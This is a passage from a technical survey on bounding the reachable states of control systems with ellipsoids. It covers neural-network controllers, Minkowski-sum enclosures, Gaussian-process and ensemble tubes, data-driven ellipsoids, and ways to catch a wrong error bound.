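The bounds on individual neurons also need updating at every step. For a first-layer neuron with weight vector w and bias d, the input wᵀx + d covers exactly the range wᵀc + d ± √(wᵀPw) as x moves over the ellipsoid. Interval arithmetic can then bound the deeper layers. If the ellipsoids shrink as the system settles, more neurons stay on or stay off across the whole ellipsoid, and the relaxation gap narrows. If the ellipsoids grow, the gap widens and makes the next ellipsoid larger still.

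The water tank shows how the excess builds up. Its level starts between 0 and 2 metres, and after one minute the smallest certified interval is [0, 1.6], while the true one is [0, 1.1]. Starting the second minute from [0, 1.6] gives a certified interval of [0, 1.28], while the true one is [0, 0.83]. The exact image of [0, 1.6] is [0, 0.98], so 0.15 metres of the final excess comes from the first minute and 0.30 metres from the second. The first minute's excess shrank from 0.5 metres to 0.15 because the tank loses water quickly above one metre. A system that pushes neighbouring states apart would have enlarged it.

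Even without a relaxation gap, enclosing the reachable set at every step in a shape that doesn't fit it adds excess that accumulates, which is called the wrapping effect. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees per step, and an analyst encloses the states in upright squares. Each new square has twice the area of the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the enclosing square has 256 times its original area.

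Ellipsoids avoid this loss because an affine map sends one ellipsoid exactly to another. Wrapping still occurs when the map bends the set or a disturbance is added. An affine step also preserves any proportional excess already present. If each step of a six-dimensional system adds 5 per cent to every half-axis, the half-axes are 63 per cent too long after ten steps and the volume is about 19 times too large.

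### Reach-SDP's two experiments

Hu and colleagues introduced this recursion for neural-network controllers under the name Reach-SDP and tested it on two systems. In both, the network imitates a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step.

For the double integrator, the network was trained on 2,420 pairs of states and control inputs. The mass starts with a position between 2.5 and 3 and a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. The analysis proved that both lie within 0.25 of zero after six steps, and that on the way the position stays within ±5 and the velocity within ±1. The enclosing sets were polytopes with eight facets, which bound the position, the velocity, their sum and their difference from above and below. Each facet needs its own program at each step, so six steps take 48 programs.

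In Hu and colleagues' quadrotor experiment, the quadrotor's state consists of three positions and three velocities. Its controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and was trained on 4,531 samples. The equations of motion are linear because the inputs are the thrust and the tangents of the pitch and roll angles. Hu and colleagues computed ten ellipsoids at intervals of 0.1 seconds, and report that the quadrotor is in a target box after one second from every permitted starting state.

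The quadrotor result is narrower than the stated specification. The specification limits each velocity to 1 metre per second, but the second position coordinate starts at 4.65 metres or more and must be at most 3.5 metres one second later. No trajectory can cover those 1.15 metres within the speed limit. The plots show only positions and the 5-metre limit on the first coordinate, so the result is best read as being about positions only.

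Hu and colleagues test ellipsoids only on the quadrotor. Their evidence that the bounds are tight is visual, with the ellipsoids plotted over the exact reachable sets in two projections. They don't give a volume ratio or any other measure of how much larger the ellipsoids are.

Everett and colleagues later measured Reach-SDP on the double integrator and compared it with faster methods:

| Method | Network and plant | Time | Error |
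|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | bounded separately | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | bounded separately | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | bounded together | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-SDP | bounded together | 42.57 s | 207 |

The methods that bound the network separately lose the link between a state and its control input at every step, and the loss compounds. Reach-LP, Everett and colleagues' method, keeps the link but uses linear bounds, which made it about 2,500 times faster than Reach-SDP here but more than seven times looser. Splitting the initial set improves both methods. These figures are not direct evidence about ellipsoids in six dimensions.

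### Several steps in one program

An analyst can avoid the intermediate ellipsoids by chaining t copies of the update map into one deep network that takes x₀ to xₜ, then enclosing its output with a single program. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, call this one-shot analysis and the step-by-step approach recursive analysis. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls them "symbolic" and "concrete", respectively.

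For ellipsoids found with the S-procedure, the larger program is never looser. Let p₀ be the quadratic function that is non-negative on the initial ellipsoid, n₁ and n₂ the weighted neuron constraints of the two steps, and eₜ = ‖Aₜxₜ + bₜ‖² − 1. The recursion proves two inequalities:

τ₁p₀ + n₁ + e₁ ≤ 0

−τ₂e₁ + n₂ + e₂ ≤ 0

Multiply the first by τ₂ and add it to the second. The intermediate ellipsoid cancels:

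τ₁τ₂p₀ + τ₂n₁ + n₂ + e₂ ≤ 0

This is a valid certificate for the two-step program, with the same final ellipsoid. The larger program can therefore always match the recursion, and may give a smaller ellipsoid. This holds if both use the same bounds on individual neurons, which is easy to arrange because any bound found during the recursion can go into the larger program.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for methods that describe each layer with its own constraints and bound the output in fixed directions. These include mixed-integer programming, linear programming and backward propagation of linear bounds. Any solution of the one-shot constraints, copied as needed, also satisfies the recursive ones, so the recursion searches a larger set and its bound is at least as loose.

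One-shot analysis does not give tighter bounds than the recursion with every method. Chen and colleagues trained a ReLU network to approximate a two-dimensional oscillator. One-shot analysis gave looser boxes than the recursion when they propagated linear bounds forward through the layers, but tighter boxes when they propagated them backward.

Covering several steps in one program does not always tighten the bound. For the tank, one program covering both minutes returns [0, 1.28], the same interval as the recursion. No shorter interval is possible because the constraints allow an equal mixture of starting levels 0 and 2 with the overflow neuron off throughout. The two-minute program does better than the recursion if the operator only needs an upper limit on the level. With a half-space as the final set, it proves that the level is at most 0.83 metres, which is exact, while the recursion through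 the interval [0, 1.6] can prove only 0.98.

The cost rises steeply with the number of steps. The quadrotor controller has 70 neurons including those that clip its output, and each extra step adds another 70. With a multiplier for every pair of neurons, the program grows as follows:

| Steps in one program | Neurons | Unknowns | Dense Newton matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 2,653 | 56 MB |
| 2 | 140 | 10,178 | 830 MB |
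| 5 | 350 | 62,153 | 31 GB |
| 10 | 700 | 246,778 | 487 GB |

Leaving out pairs that link different steps would reduce the last row to 26,278 unknowns and 5.5 gigabytes. Depth is also a problem, because ten steps of this controller form a 40-layer network, and the solver that Ueda and colleagues tested already failed on most ten-layer networks. The analyst also needs a separate program for each time at which they want a bound.

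A compromise is to cover a few steps at a time, so the quadrotor's ten steps become five two-step programs. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) does this with boxes and reports that longer windows give tighter bounds because they avoid the error from re-enclosing the set at each step. For ellipsoids, two-step windows are a sensible first attempt when the recursion narrowly fails, since memory is still manageable.

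### Adding a disturbance

Wind, friction and other effects that the update map omits also act on real systems. Suppose the next state is f(x) + w, where the disturbance w can be any point of an ellipsoid centred at zero. The error of a learned model can also be treated as a disturbance once there is a bound on it. The set of possible next states is then the Minkowski sum of the image of the current set under f and the disturbance ellipsoid, which contains every sum of a point from the first and a point from the second.

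Let the two sets be ellipsoids with shape matrices P₁ and P₂. Their sum is centred at the sum of their centres, but in general it is not an ellipsoid. Halder (2018), in *On the Parameterized Computation of Minimum Volume Outer Ellipsoid of Minkowski Sum*, collects several equivalent formulas for enclosing it, of which the simplest is

P(β) = (1 + 1/β)P₁ + (1 + β)P₂, for any β > 0

To see why this works, compare half-widths in the direction of a unit vector u. The two ellipsoids have half-widths g = √(uᵀP₁u) and h = √(uᵀP₂u), and their sum has half-width g + h. Since 2gh ≤ g²/β + βh²,

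(g + h)² ≤ (1 + 1/β)g² + (1 + β)h² = uᵀP(β)u

The new ellipsoid is at least as wide as the sum in every direction, so it contains the sum. The two widths are equal in the directions where g/h = β, so the choice of β determines where the enclosure is tight.

As an example, take two thin ellipses at right angles:

P₁ = diag(1, 0.01) and P₂ = diag(0.01, 1)

With β = 1, the formula gives 2P₁ + 2P₂ = 2.02·I, a disc of radius √2.02 ≈ 1.42. The sum's half-width along each axis is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the disc is 29 per cent too wide there. The disc touches the sum only along the diagonals. The sum looks like a square with rounded corners and has an area of about 4.63, compared with 6.35 for the disc.

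No smaller ellipse contains the sum. The smallest enclosing ellipse is unique and a quarter turn leaves the sum unchanged, so that ellipse must be a disc, and this is the smallest disc that reaches the corners. The 37 per cent excess therefore comes entirely from using an ellipse. A poor choice of β would add more area, such as another 6 per cent with β = 2.

### Choosing β

For two ellipsoids, the minimum-trace formula given earlier is P(β) with

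β = √(tr P₁ / tr P₂)

The volume criterion needs a short iteration. Let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of P₁⁻¹P₂. The derivative of log det P(β) is zero when

Σ (1 − β²λᵢ)/(1 + βλᵢ) = 0

Halder writes this equation as a polynomial whose coefficients change sign only once, so it has exactly one positive root, which is the minimum. Rearranging the equation gives an update to repeat until β stops changing:

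β ← √( Σ 1/(1 + βλᵢ) ÷ Σ λᵢ/(1 + βλᵢ) )

Halder proves that the iteration converges to the root from any positive starting value. Each pair of ellipsoids requires one eigenvalue calculation, and the updates take almost no computation.

In the example of the two thin ellipses, both criteria choose β = 1. They disagree if the state lies in a unit disc and a gust pushes it by up to 2 along the first coordinate only. Then P₁ = I and P₂ = diag(4, 0), the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and the update simplifies to β ← √(β + ½). Starting from β = 1, the update gives 1.22, 1.31, 1.35 and 1.36, and it converges to (1 + √3)/2 ≈ 1.37. The trace formula gives 0.71 instead.

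| Set | Half-width along the gust | Half-width across it | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sum | 3.00 | 1.00 | 11.1 |
| Smallest trace | 3.04 | 1.55 | 14.8 |
| Smallest volume | 3.35 | 1.32 | 13.8 |

The reachable set of a linear system after t steps is the sum of t + 1 ellipsoids, one from the initial set and one from each disturbance. An analyst can combine them recursively, two at a time, choosing the best β for each pair, or solve one larger SDP that chooses all the weights together. In his later paper, Halder compared the two methods on a planar system with two inputs. The areas were equal after one step, but the pairwise ellipse was 5 per cent larger after five steps and 9 per cent larger after ten (120.85 against 111.23). Both methods search the same family of ellipsoids, but the pairwise method gives a looser bound because it minimises the intermediate areas, which do not matter for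 the final bound. A 9 per cent larger area is acceptable given how much faster the pairwise method runs.

When the system includes a network, the analyst can again enclose f(x) with the SDP first and then apply the formula for P(β). The other option is to add w to the variables in the LMI, with its own multiplier and the constraint 1 − wᵀW⁻¹w ≥ 0, where W is the disturbance's shape matrix. This adds only as many rows as w has entries, and by the same cancellation as before, the resulting bound is never looser than that of the two-step method. Enclosing f(x) separately is mainly useful when the disturbance bound changes often, because the analyst then has to solve the slow SDP only once per step.

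### Varying the matrix continuously

Many physical systems come as differential equations, ẋ = f(x), instead of step-by-step updates. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, let the enclosing set change continuously along with the state. Their method covers many shapes, but for an ellipsoid it uses a centre c(t), a matrix A(t) and a radius r(t):

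{x : ‖A(x − c)‖ ≤ r}

They call A the shape matrix; in the terms used here, A/r is the scaling matrix. The centre follows an ordinary trajectory of the system. For a linear system ẋ = Fx, the rule Ȧ = −AF keeps A(x − c) constant along every trajectory. The radius also stays constant, and the ellipsoid is exact at all times.

For a nonlinear system, A may change in any way at all, as long as r grows fast enough to compensate. Write Ȧ = U, and suppose that throughout the ellipsoid f(x) − f(c) = M(x − c) for some M in the convex hull of known matrices M₁, …, Mₖ. Interval bounds on the derivatives of f supply such matrices. Without disturbances, a sufficient rule is

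ṙ = maxᵢ μ(UA⁻¹ + AMᵢA⁻¹) · r

where μ(B), the logarithmic norm, is the largest eigenvalue of ½(B + Bᵀ). It bounds the rate at which ‖A(x − c)‖ can grow relative to its size. A disturbance adds a further term to ṙ.

Older methods hold A fixed over a time interval, which can loosen the bound even for a pure rotation. For example, if the state turns at one radian per second and the initial ellipse has half-axes 1 and 2, holding A fixed gives μ = 0.75, and after a quarter turn the half-axes have grown by a factor of e^(0.75π/2) ≈ 3.2. With Ȧ = −AF, the ellipse turns with the state and keeps its size.

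For nonlinear systems, Harapanahalli and Coogan start from the corresponding rule U = −A·Df(c), where Df(c) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the centre. This cancels the linear part of the motion and leaves only the differences Mᵢ − Df(c), which are small when the ellipsoid is small. In their first paper, they found the growth rate at each time step by solving an SDP with one unknown. For a robot arm with four states, computing ten seconds of motion in steps of 0.01 seconds took 18.6 seconds.

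Their follow-up, *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2026), replaces the SDP with the logarithmic norm and adds an adjustable term to U. It then treats the choice of that term as a control problem, whose cost is the size of the final ellipsoid:

−log det(AᵀA/r²)

This is twice the logarithm of the volume, up to a constant. The algorithm simulates c, A and r forward, works backwards from the final cost to find how changing U at each moment would affect that cost, then adjusts U and repeats. The rule for r guarantees containment for any U, so a poor U only makes the ellipsoid larger. Every iterate that reaches the final time is therefore a valid bound, and the analyst can stop at any point.

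For the robot arm, Harapanahalli and Coogan chose an initial ellipsoid with 39 times the volume of the largest one in an earlier comparison. In the first four iterations, the bound grew past a preset size before the end of the ten-second horizon. The fifth covered the full horizon, and later iterations reduced the final volume. All 20 iterations took 7.5 seconds.

The Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with a repeating cycle, was harder. The initial set was a disc of radius 0.0125 and the horizon was seven seconds. The starting rule worked well at first, but its error built up and the bound did not last the full seven seconds. After 1,500 iterations, which took 23.8 seconds, the bound lasted the whole horizon. The final solution uses a larger ellipsoid early on to get a smaller one at the end, which a recursion that minimises the volume at every step cannot do. Ovseevich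 and Chernousko found the same weakness in minimising growth at each instant, and it causes the 9 per cent loss in Halder's pairwise method.

Neither example contains a neural network. The follow-up assumes that f has continuous derivatives, which holds for tanh networks but not for ReLU networks, and interval bounds on a network's derivatives may be loose enough to make r grow quickly. The guarantee applies only to the exact solution of the equations for c, A and r, but the experiments approximate it with Euler steps of 0.01 seconds. A formal proof would need to bound that integration error, much as the inflation step does for an SDP solver's residual.

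## Allowing for error in the learned model

A proof about a learned model applies to the real system only with a bound on the difference between them. Suppose the real water level after a minute can differ from the tank formula's by up to 0.05 metres. The formula gives at most 1.1 metres, so the real level can reach 1.15. If the safety limit is 1.12 metres, the operator could prove that the formula's level stays below the limit even though the real level can exceed it.

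### Adding a known error bound

Write the real system as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + g(xₜ)

where f is the model and g is its unknown error. Suppose that for every x in some region D, g(x) lies in an ellipsoid centred at zero with shape matrix W. If R̄ₜ lies in D, the analyst can add the error like any other disturbance, using the formula for P(β). Error bounds often come one coordinate at a time, as |gᵢ(x)| ≤ dᵢ. The smallest ellipsoid around that box has shape matrix n·diag(d₁², …, dₙ²), so its half-axes are √n times the box's half-widths.

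Measurements bound the model's error only at the tested states. A Lipschitz constant extends the bound to the states between them. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. For the tank, exact readings at 11 levels, one every 0.2 metres, put every level within 0.1 metres of a tested one. If the error is at most 0.03 metres at each tested level and has Lipschitz constant 0.2, it is at most 0.03 + 0.2·0.1 = 0.05 metres everywhere. A grid with 11 values per state would need about 1.8 million tests for a six-state quadrotor, so most methods for larger systems use a statistical model instead.

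### Where the bound has to hold

The error bound must hold throughout the tube of ellipsoids, but the tube itself depends on the error bound. With a fixed controller and discrete time steps, the analyst can avoid this circularity by working one step at a time. After computing R̄ₜ, the analyst checks that it lies in D, uses the bound to compute R̄ₜ₊₁, and then repeats the check. If an ellipsoid extends outside D, the proof covers that time step but no later ones.

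Choosing D is less simple, because the worst error over a larger region is usually larger. Take the model f(x) = 0.9x with an error of at most 0.05x², and start from |x| ≤ 1. If D is the interval |x| ≤ r, the half-width w of the tube grows by the rule

w ← 0.9w + 0.05r²

With r = 1.5, the half-width approaches 1.125 and the tube never leaves D. With r = 3, the half-width moves towards 4.5 and the tube leaves D at the ninth step. Recomputing the worst error over each interval instead of over D gives half-widths of 0.95, 0.90, and so on towards zero.

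The mutual dependence of the tube and the error bound is harder to handle when a planner chooses the controls and the tube together, since every change of control moves the tube and changes the error bound. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, study this problem for linearisation error, the error from replacing a nonlinear map with a linear one along a planned path. They require the bound to hold for every state and control in the closed-loop reachable set. According to their survey, many earlier planners ignore the linearisation error, estimate it from samples (which can miss the worst case), assume a bound is given, or use one loose constant for the whole state space.

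Their own bounds are local and differentiable, so the planner can move the path towards places where the linearisation error is small. For network models, a neural-network verifier supplies linear upper and lower bounds over the current region. The resulting planner encloses states in zonotopes (polytopes formed by adding line segments) and handles systems with up to 168 states. But the linearisation error is the difference between a network and its own linear approximation, so a tight bound on it sharpens the proof about the network but does not account for how the network differs from the real system.

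### Gaussian-process tubes

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function's value at any input and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) used a Gaussian process to learn the error g of a known physical model f, and used ellipsoids to propagate the resulting uncertainty forward in time. Later work, including the ensemble method below, builds on their construction.

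Let z = (x; u) be a state and control input, and let y list the model errors recorded so far, with measurement noise of size λ. A kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar the error should be at two inputs. The prediction and its variance are

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹k(z)

where K holds the kernel values between recorded inputs and the vector k(z) holds those between z and each recorded input. With a single reading, λ = 0.1 and k(z, z) = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.1 at the recorded input and close to 1 far from it.

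To turn σ into an error bound, Koller and colleagues assume that g is smooth in a specific sense: its norm in the function space generated by the kernel is at most B. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every coordinate of the error satisfies

|gⱼ(z) − μⱼ(z)| ≤ βσⱼ(z), with β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

at every input z at once. (This β has nothing to do with the weight in P(β).) The number γ is the most information that a data set of this size could give about g, and grows as data accumulate. With B = 1, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, β is 2.6 if γ is 10 and 5.1 if γ is 100.

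One step of the tube starts from an ellipsoid with centre c and shape matrix Q. Linearise f at the centre, with matrix of derivatives F, and treat g as constant over the ellipsoid. The linear part of the next set is then an ellipsoid with centre f(c, u) + μ(c, u) and shape matrix FQFᵀ. If l = √λmax(Q) is the ellipsoid's longest half-axis, the remaining error in coordinate j is at most

dⱼ = βσⱼ(c, u) + L_g·l + ½L_∇f,ⱼ·l²

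These terms cover the statistical error at the centre, the change in g between the centre and the edge, and the curvature of f. L_g and L_∇f,ⱼ are Lipschitz constants of g and of the gradient of fⱼ. To complete the step, the method encloses the box with half-widths dⱼ in an ellipsoid and adds that ellipsoid to the linear part. The printed conversion from box to ellipsoid uses √n·diag(d) as the shape matrix, but it should use the square of that matrix, n·diag(d²). The printed version gives an ellipsoid that is too large when the half-widths are small and fails to contain the box when they add up to more than √n.

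The term L_g·l can determine whether the tube grows. Suppose f(x) = 0.8x, the statistical error is 0.02 and the starting half-width is 0.5. With L_g = 0.1, the next half-width is 0.4 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.47, and later ones shrink towards 0.2. With L_g = 0.25, the half-width grows by 5 per cent plus 0.02 at each step, although the known physics alone would shrink it.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) reduces this loss by linearising the learned mean μ as well. If μ has slope −0.2, the linear factor falls from 0.8 to 0.6, whereas the earlier version would have added at least 0.2 to it. The new remainder depends on the Lipschitz constants of σ and of the gradients of f and μ. The analyst knows all three functions and so does not need to guess L_g.

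The probability 1 − δ applies to the whole tube because, if the confidence bound holds at every input, each step follows by geometry and adds no further chance of failure. By contrast, a method with an independent 1 per cent chance of failure at each step would complete 100 steps without failure only about 37 per cent of the time. The 2019 paper explicitly assumes that the model is calibrated over the permitted region of states and controls, and notes that the guarantee holds only if every ellipsoid stays inside that region.

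Koller and colleagues set β to 2 in their experiments on a simulated inverted pendulum because the theoretical value can be too cautious. For a normal distribution, two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of the values at one input, which is much weaker than covering every input at once. The theorem therefore applies to the experiments only if 2 happens to be large enough. Even with this smaller β, the tubes grew quickly. The controller had to plan a return to a safe region, and it explored best with four-step plans. With five steps, the final ellipsoid was too large for it to explore effectively at first.

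Adding up worst-case errors step by step ignores that g is one fixed function. The ellipsoids allow the error to push the state up at one step and down at the next, even if the state has hardly moved. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) avoids most of this conservatism by drawing a finite number of whole functions from the Gaussian process and simulating each one. Small balls around the simulated states account for the remaining difference from the true function, and their union contains the true trajectory with high probability. The balls can still grow exponentially with the horizon, but from a much smaller initial error. An analyst can enclose the balls at each step in a single ellipsoid if needed.

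### UPSi and the certain set

Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, so reinforcement learning often uses an ensemble of neural networks instead. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues build ellipsoidal tubes from such an ensemble. Their method, UPSi, is a safety filter that changes a learning agent's proposed action only as much as needed to keep the predicted tube within the limits.

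Each of the E networks predicts a mean μₑ and a diagonal noise covariance Σₑ for the next state. UPSi combines them into a noise estimate, a mean prediction and a measure of disagreement:

Σ̄ = ( (1/E) Σₑ Σₑ⁻¹ )⁻¹ (where the first Σₑ on the right denotes a sum over the networks)

μ̄ = Σ̄ · average of Σₑ⁻¹μₑ

Σ̂ = average of (μₑ − μ̄)(μₑ − μ̄)ᵀ

The matrix G = Σ̄(Σ̄ + Σ̂)⁻¹ compares the noise with the total uncertainty. The certain set contains the state-action pairs where the average diagonal entry of G is at least a threshold ξ. For example, if two networks predict 1.0 and 1.2, each with noise variance 0.04, the mean is 1.1, the disagreement is 0.01 and G is 0.8. The pair is in the certain set if ξ = 0.7 but not if ξ = 0.9. If the networks predicted a noise variance of only 0.0004 with the same disagreement, G would be about 0.04.

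The tube starts at the measured state with P = 0. Its centre follows μ̄. Let F be the linearised closed-loop matrix A + BK, where the feedback K corrects deviations from the planned path. Each update then has two parts:

Q = (1 + 1/β)FPFᵀ + (1 + β)εΣ̄

P⁺ = (1 + 1/τ)Q + (1 + τ)e²I

The weights β and τ minimise the trace at each sum. The number ε bounds the squared length of the normalised noise, and e bounds the linearisation error:

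e = ½ℓ_∇μ(√λmax(P) + √λmax(KPKᵀ))² + ℓ_L√ε·√(λmax(P) + λmax(KPKᵀ))

The ℓ_∇μ term covers the curvature of the true mean dynamics, and the ℓ_L term covers the change in noise level across the tube. In one dimension, the half-widths add. For example, if the current half-width is 0.1, F = 0.9, K = 0, the noise half-width is 0.02, ℓ_∇μ = 1 and ℓ_L√ε = 0.05, then e = 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01 and the next half-width is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.12.

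This sum does not allow for error in the model's mean. If μ̄ were off by 0.03, a real state could be 0.14 from the predicted centre and outside the tube. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that, within the certain set, the model's mean matches the true mean and no network underestimates the noise. It also assumes that the true dynamics are smooth, with known constants. Under these assumptions, Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the bounded noise can produce.

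The disagreement Σ̂ is used only to determine which pairs count as certain, so it does not enter the tube either. In one dimension, a pair can count as certain at ξ = 0.9 when the standard deviation of the disagreement is up to a third of the noise's, and at ξ = 0.7 when it is up to 65 per cent. Networks that all make the same error do not disagree, so G equals 1 however large the error is. An analyst who can bound the remaining bias by b could add b²I as another ellipsoid at each step, and the tube would then allow for that bias instead of assuming it is zero.

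UPSi deals with the circularity by making certainty a constraint on the plan, so the filter can choose only actions that keep the whole tube in the certain set. The score at the tube's centre must exceed ξ by at least the largest possible drop in the score between the centre and the edge. That margin is a Lipschitz constant ℓ_G times √(λmax(P) + λmax(KPKᵀ)).

### How much of UPSi the experiments test

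Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the full tube update on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole and has four state variables. They trained five networks on 30,000 rollouts, used the simulator's own constants for ε, ℓ_∇μ and ℓ_L, and ran 100,000 simulations from one starting state. No simulated trajectory left the tube, so the true exit rate for that start and noise distribution is below 0.003 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But the experiment used an accurate model with known constants, which is the easiest case.

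The filter that they tested during reinforcement learning is much simpler. It drops the remainder e and the feedback K, and requires only the centre of the tube to be in the certain set. It also adds noise covariances directly, as one would for independent random errors:

Q⁺ = FQFᵀ + Σ̄

and multiplies the result by ε. With F = 1, ten equal noise terms of half-width r then give a total of 3.2r, whereas the worst case is 10r. The filter also uses penalties in place of hard constraints and approximates the final safe set from samples. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that these changes break the formal guarantee.

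The table below lists settings and results from a comparison of UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter that uses a network ensemble without a certainty constraint. The last two columns give the share of training steps at which each filter found no feasible plan.

| Task | States | Threshold ξ | Predicted probability inside the ellipsoid | UPSi | XMPSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.9 | 70% | 0.04% | 0.56% |
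| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.7 | 95% | 0.75% | 7.15% |
| Drone | 12 | 0.9 | 40% | 0.42% | 0.65% |

Over eight random seeds per task, UPSi also led to fewer constraint violations than XMPSC, with similar task performance. The reduction was larger on the cart-pole and the drone. UPSi also intervened more often, changing at least 81 per cent of the actions in the drone evaluations, compared with at most 39 per cent for XMPSC. Each drone plan took 10 to 26 seconds on average, which is too slow for real flight.

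These results support the certainty constraint as a practical safeguard, but they give little evidence on whether the ellipsoids work as bounds. For the drone, the ellipsoid left out 60 per cent of the outcomes that the model itself predicted.

### Fitting ellipsoids to trajectories without a model

An analyst with enough recorded trajectories can skip the model. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, take N trajectories of the whole system and fit one set to the recorded states at each time step. For ellipsoids, their log-determinant program is

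minimise Σₖ (−log det Aₖ + ρ Σᵢ ξᵢ)

subject to ‖Aₖxₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ + bₖ‖ ≤ 1 + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

for every trajectory i and time k. The slack variable ξᵢ (unrelated to UPSi's threshold) lets trajectory i leave the ellipsoids at a price. A small ρ gives smaller ellipsoids that may leave out unusual trajectories, and a large enough ρ forces all of them inside. To allow for corrupted data, the program can replace each recorded trajectory with the corners of a small region around it.

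The guarantee concerns a new trajectory drawn from the same distribution. Let V be the probability that it leaves the ellipsoids at any step. Count the sampled trajectories that touch a boundary or lie outside, and call the count s. For a chosen β between 0 and 1, solve

C(N, s)t^(N−s) − (β/2N) Σᵢ₌ₛ^(N−1) C(i, s)t^(i−s) − (β/6N) Σᵢ₌N₊₁^(4N) C(i, s)t^(i−s) = 0

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from N. For s < N, the equation has two non-negative roots. One minus the smaller root is an upper bound on V, and one minus the larger root, or zero if that is negative, is a lower bound. Both bounds hold with confidence at least 1 − β over the draw of the N trajectories. If the program used corrupted copies of the data, V also counts new trajectories that a corruption of the same size could push outside.

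For N = 1,000, s = 20 and β = 0.01, V is between about 0.8 and 4.0 per cent. More flexible shapes tend to weaken the guarantee because more trajectories can touch them. Twenty-six planar ellipses, one for each step from 0 to 25, have 130 free parameters. If 130 trajectories touched or left them, the upper bound on V would rise to about 17 per cent.

The proof requires independent trajectories. States within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way, but a thousand overlapping windows cut from one long recording are not a thousand independent samples, since they might all share the same conditions, such as wind. The new trajectory must also come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, including the same controller, so retuning the controller requires new data. The ellipsoid at each step is not computed from the previous one, so extending the tube past the last recorded step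 requires longer trajectories.

Pantazis and Chong partly relax the requirement that the distribution stay the same. Suppose the program allowed for data corruption of size R, and the new distribution is within a Wasserstein distance m of the old one. This distance is roughly how far trajectories must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The upper bound on V then rises by at most m/R. In their test of this result, m was 0.0243, so an R of 0.243 would add at most 10 percentage points to the bound.

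They simulated a two-state nonlinear system for 25 steps, with 500 or 1,000 training trajectories and several values of ρ. The measured exit rates stayed below the theoretical bounds for balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes, both with corrupted data and after a small change in distribution. However, the ellipsoids had fixed shapes, and the program chose only their centres and sizes. The same theorem applies to the log-determinant version if its solution is unique, but its count s and its bounds could differ.

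### What each guarantee rests on

| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Known error bound | Every trajectory from the initial set stays in the tube | The bound holds at every state the tube covers |
| Gaussian-process tube | With probability at least 1 − δ, the true state stays in the tube at every step | The error is smooth enough for the chosen B, and the noise bound and Lipschitz constants are right |
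| UPSi tube, full version | The state stays in the tube for every noise sequence within the assumed bound | The mean is exact and the noise not underestimated in the certain set, and the smoothness constants are right |
| Ellipsoids fitted to trajectories | With confidence 1 − β, a new trajectory leaves with at most a stated probability | The training trajectories are independent and match those met in use |

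In different rows, 1 per cent means different things. With δ = 0.01, a Gaussian-process tube has a 99 per cent chance of containing all of the next 1,000 runs, but if the confidence bound is wrong, many of those runs may leave the tube. With ellipsoids fitted to trajectories and an exit probability of 1 per cent, about ten of the 1,000 runs would leave even if every assumption held. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that can stop, but not for an aircraft.

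A known error bound is the best basis for a safety proof when the system has few states or its physics limits the error. Fitted ellipsoids need the weakest assumptions about the dynamics and suit a finished controller that engineers can run many times. The Gaussian-process and UPSi tubes are more useful while a system is still learning, because their uncertainty estimates can change with each new batch of data.

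### Catching a wrong error bound

The most direct test of the bound uses transitions held out of training. For each recorded state x and next state x⁺, the analyst computes the residual r = x⁺ − f(x) and checks whether rᵀW⁻¹r ≤ 1. A single clear violation disproves a bound meant to hold at every state. Sensor errors in x and x⁺ also affect r, so the analyst must allow for them before attributing a violation to the model. The tests should cover the outer parts of the tube, near the safety limits, because training data are often plentiful only near normal operation.

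Residuals can reveal a problem even when they all stay inside the ellipsoid. UPSi assumes zero bias, so the residuals in any small part of the certain set should average close to zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and 100 residuals from one area average 0.006, the average is three standard errors from zero, which is good evidence of a shared error that comparing the networks with each other might never show.

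Pairs of residuals can disprove a Lipschitz constant. If the model's error is measured as 0.10 at one state and 0.16 at a second state 0.2 away, and each measurement could be wrong by 0.01, the true error changes by at least 0.04 between them. L_g must then be at least 0.2, and a tube computed with L_g = 0.1 is invalid. Data can only raise the lower limit on L_g, so a constant that passes this test may still be too small.

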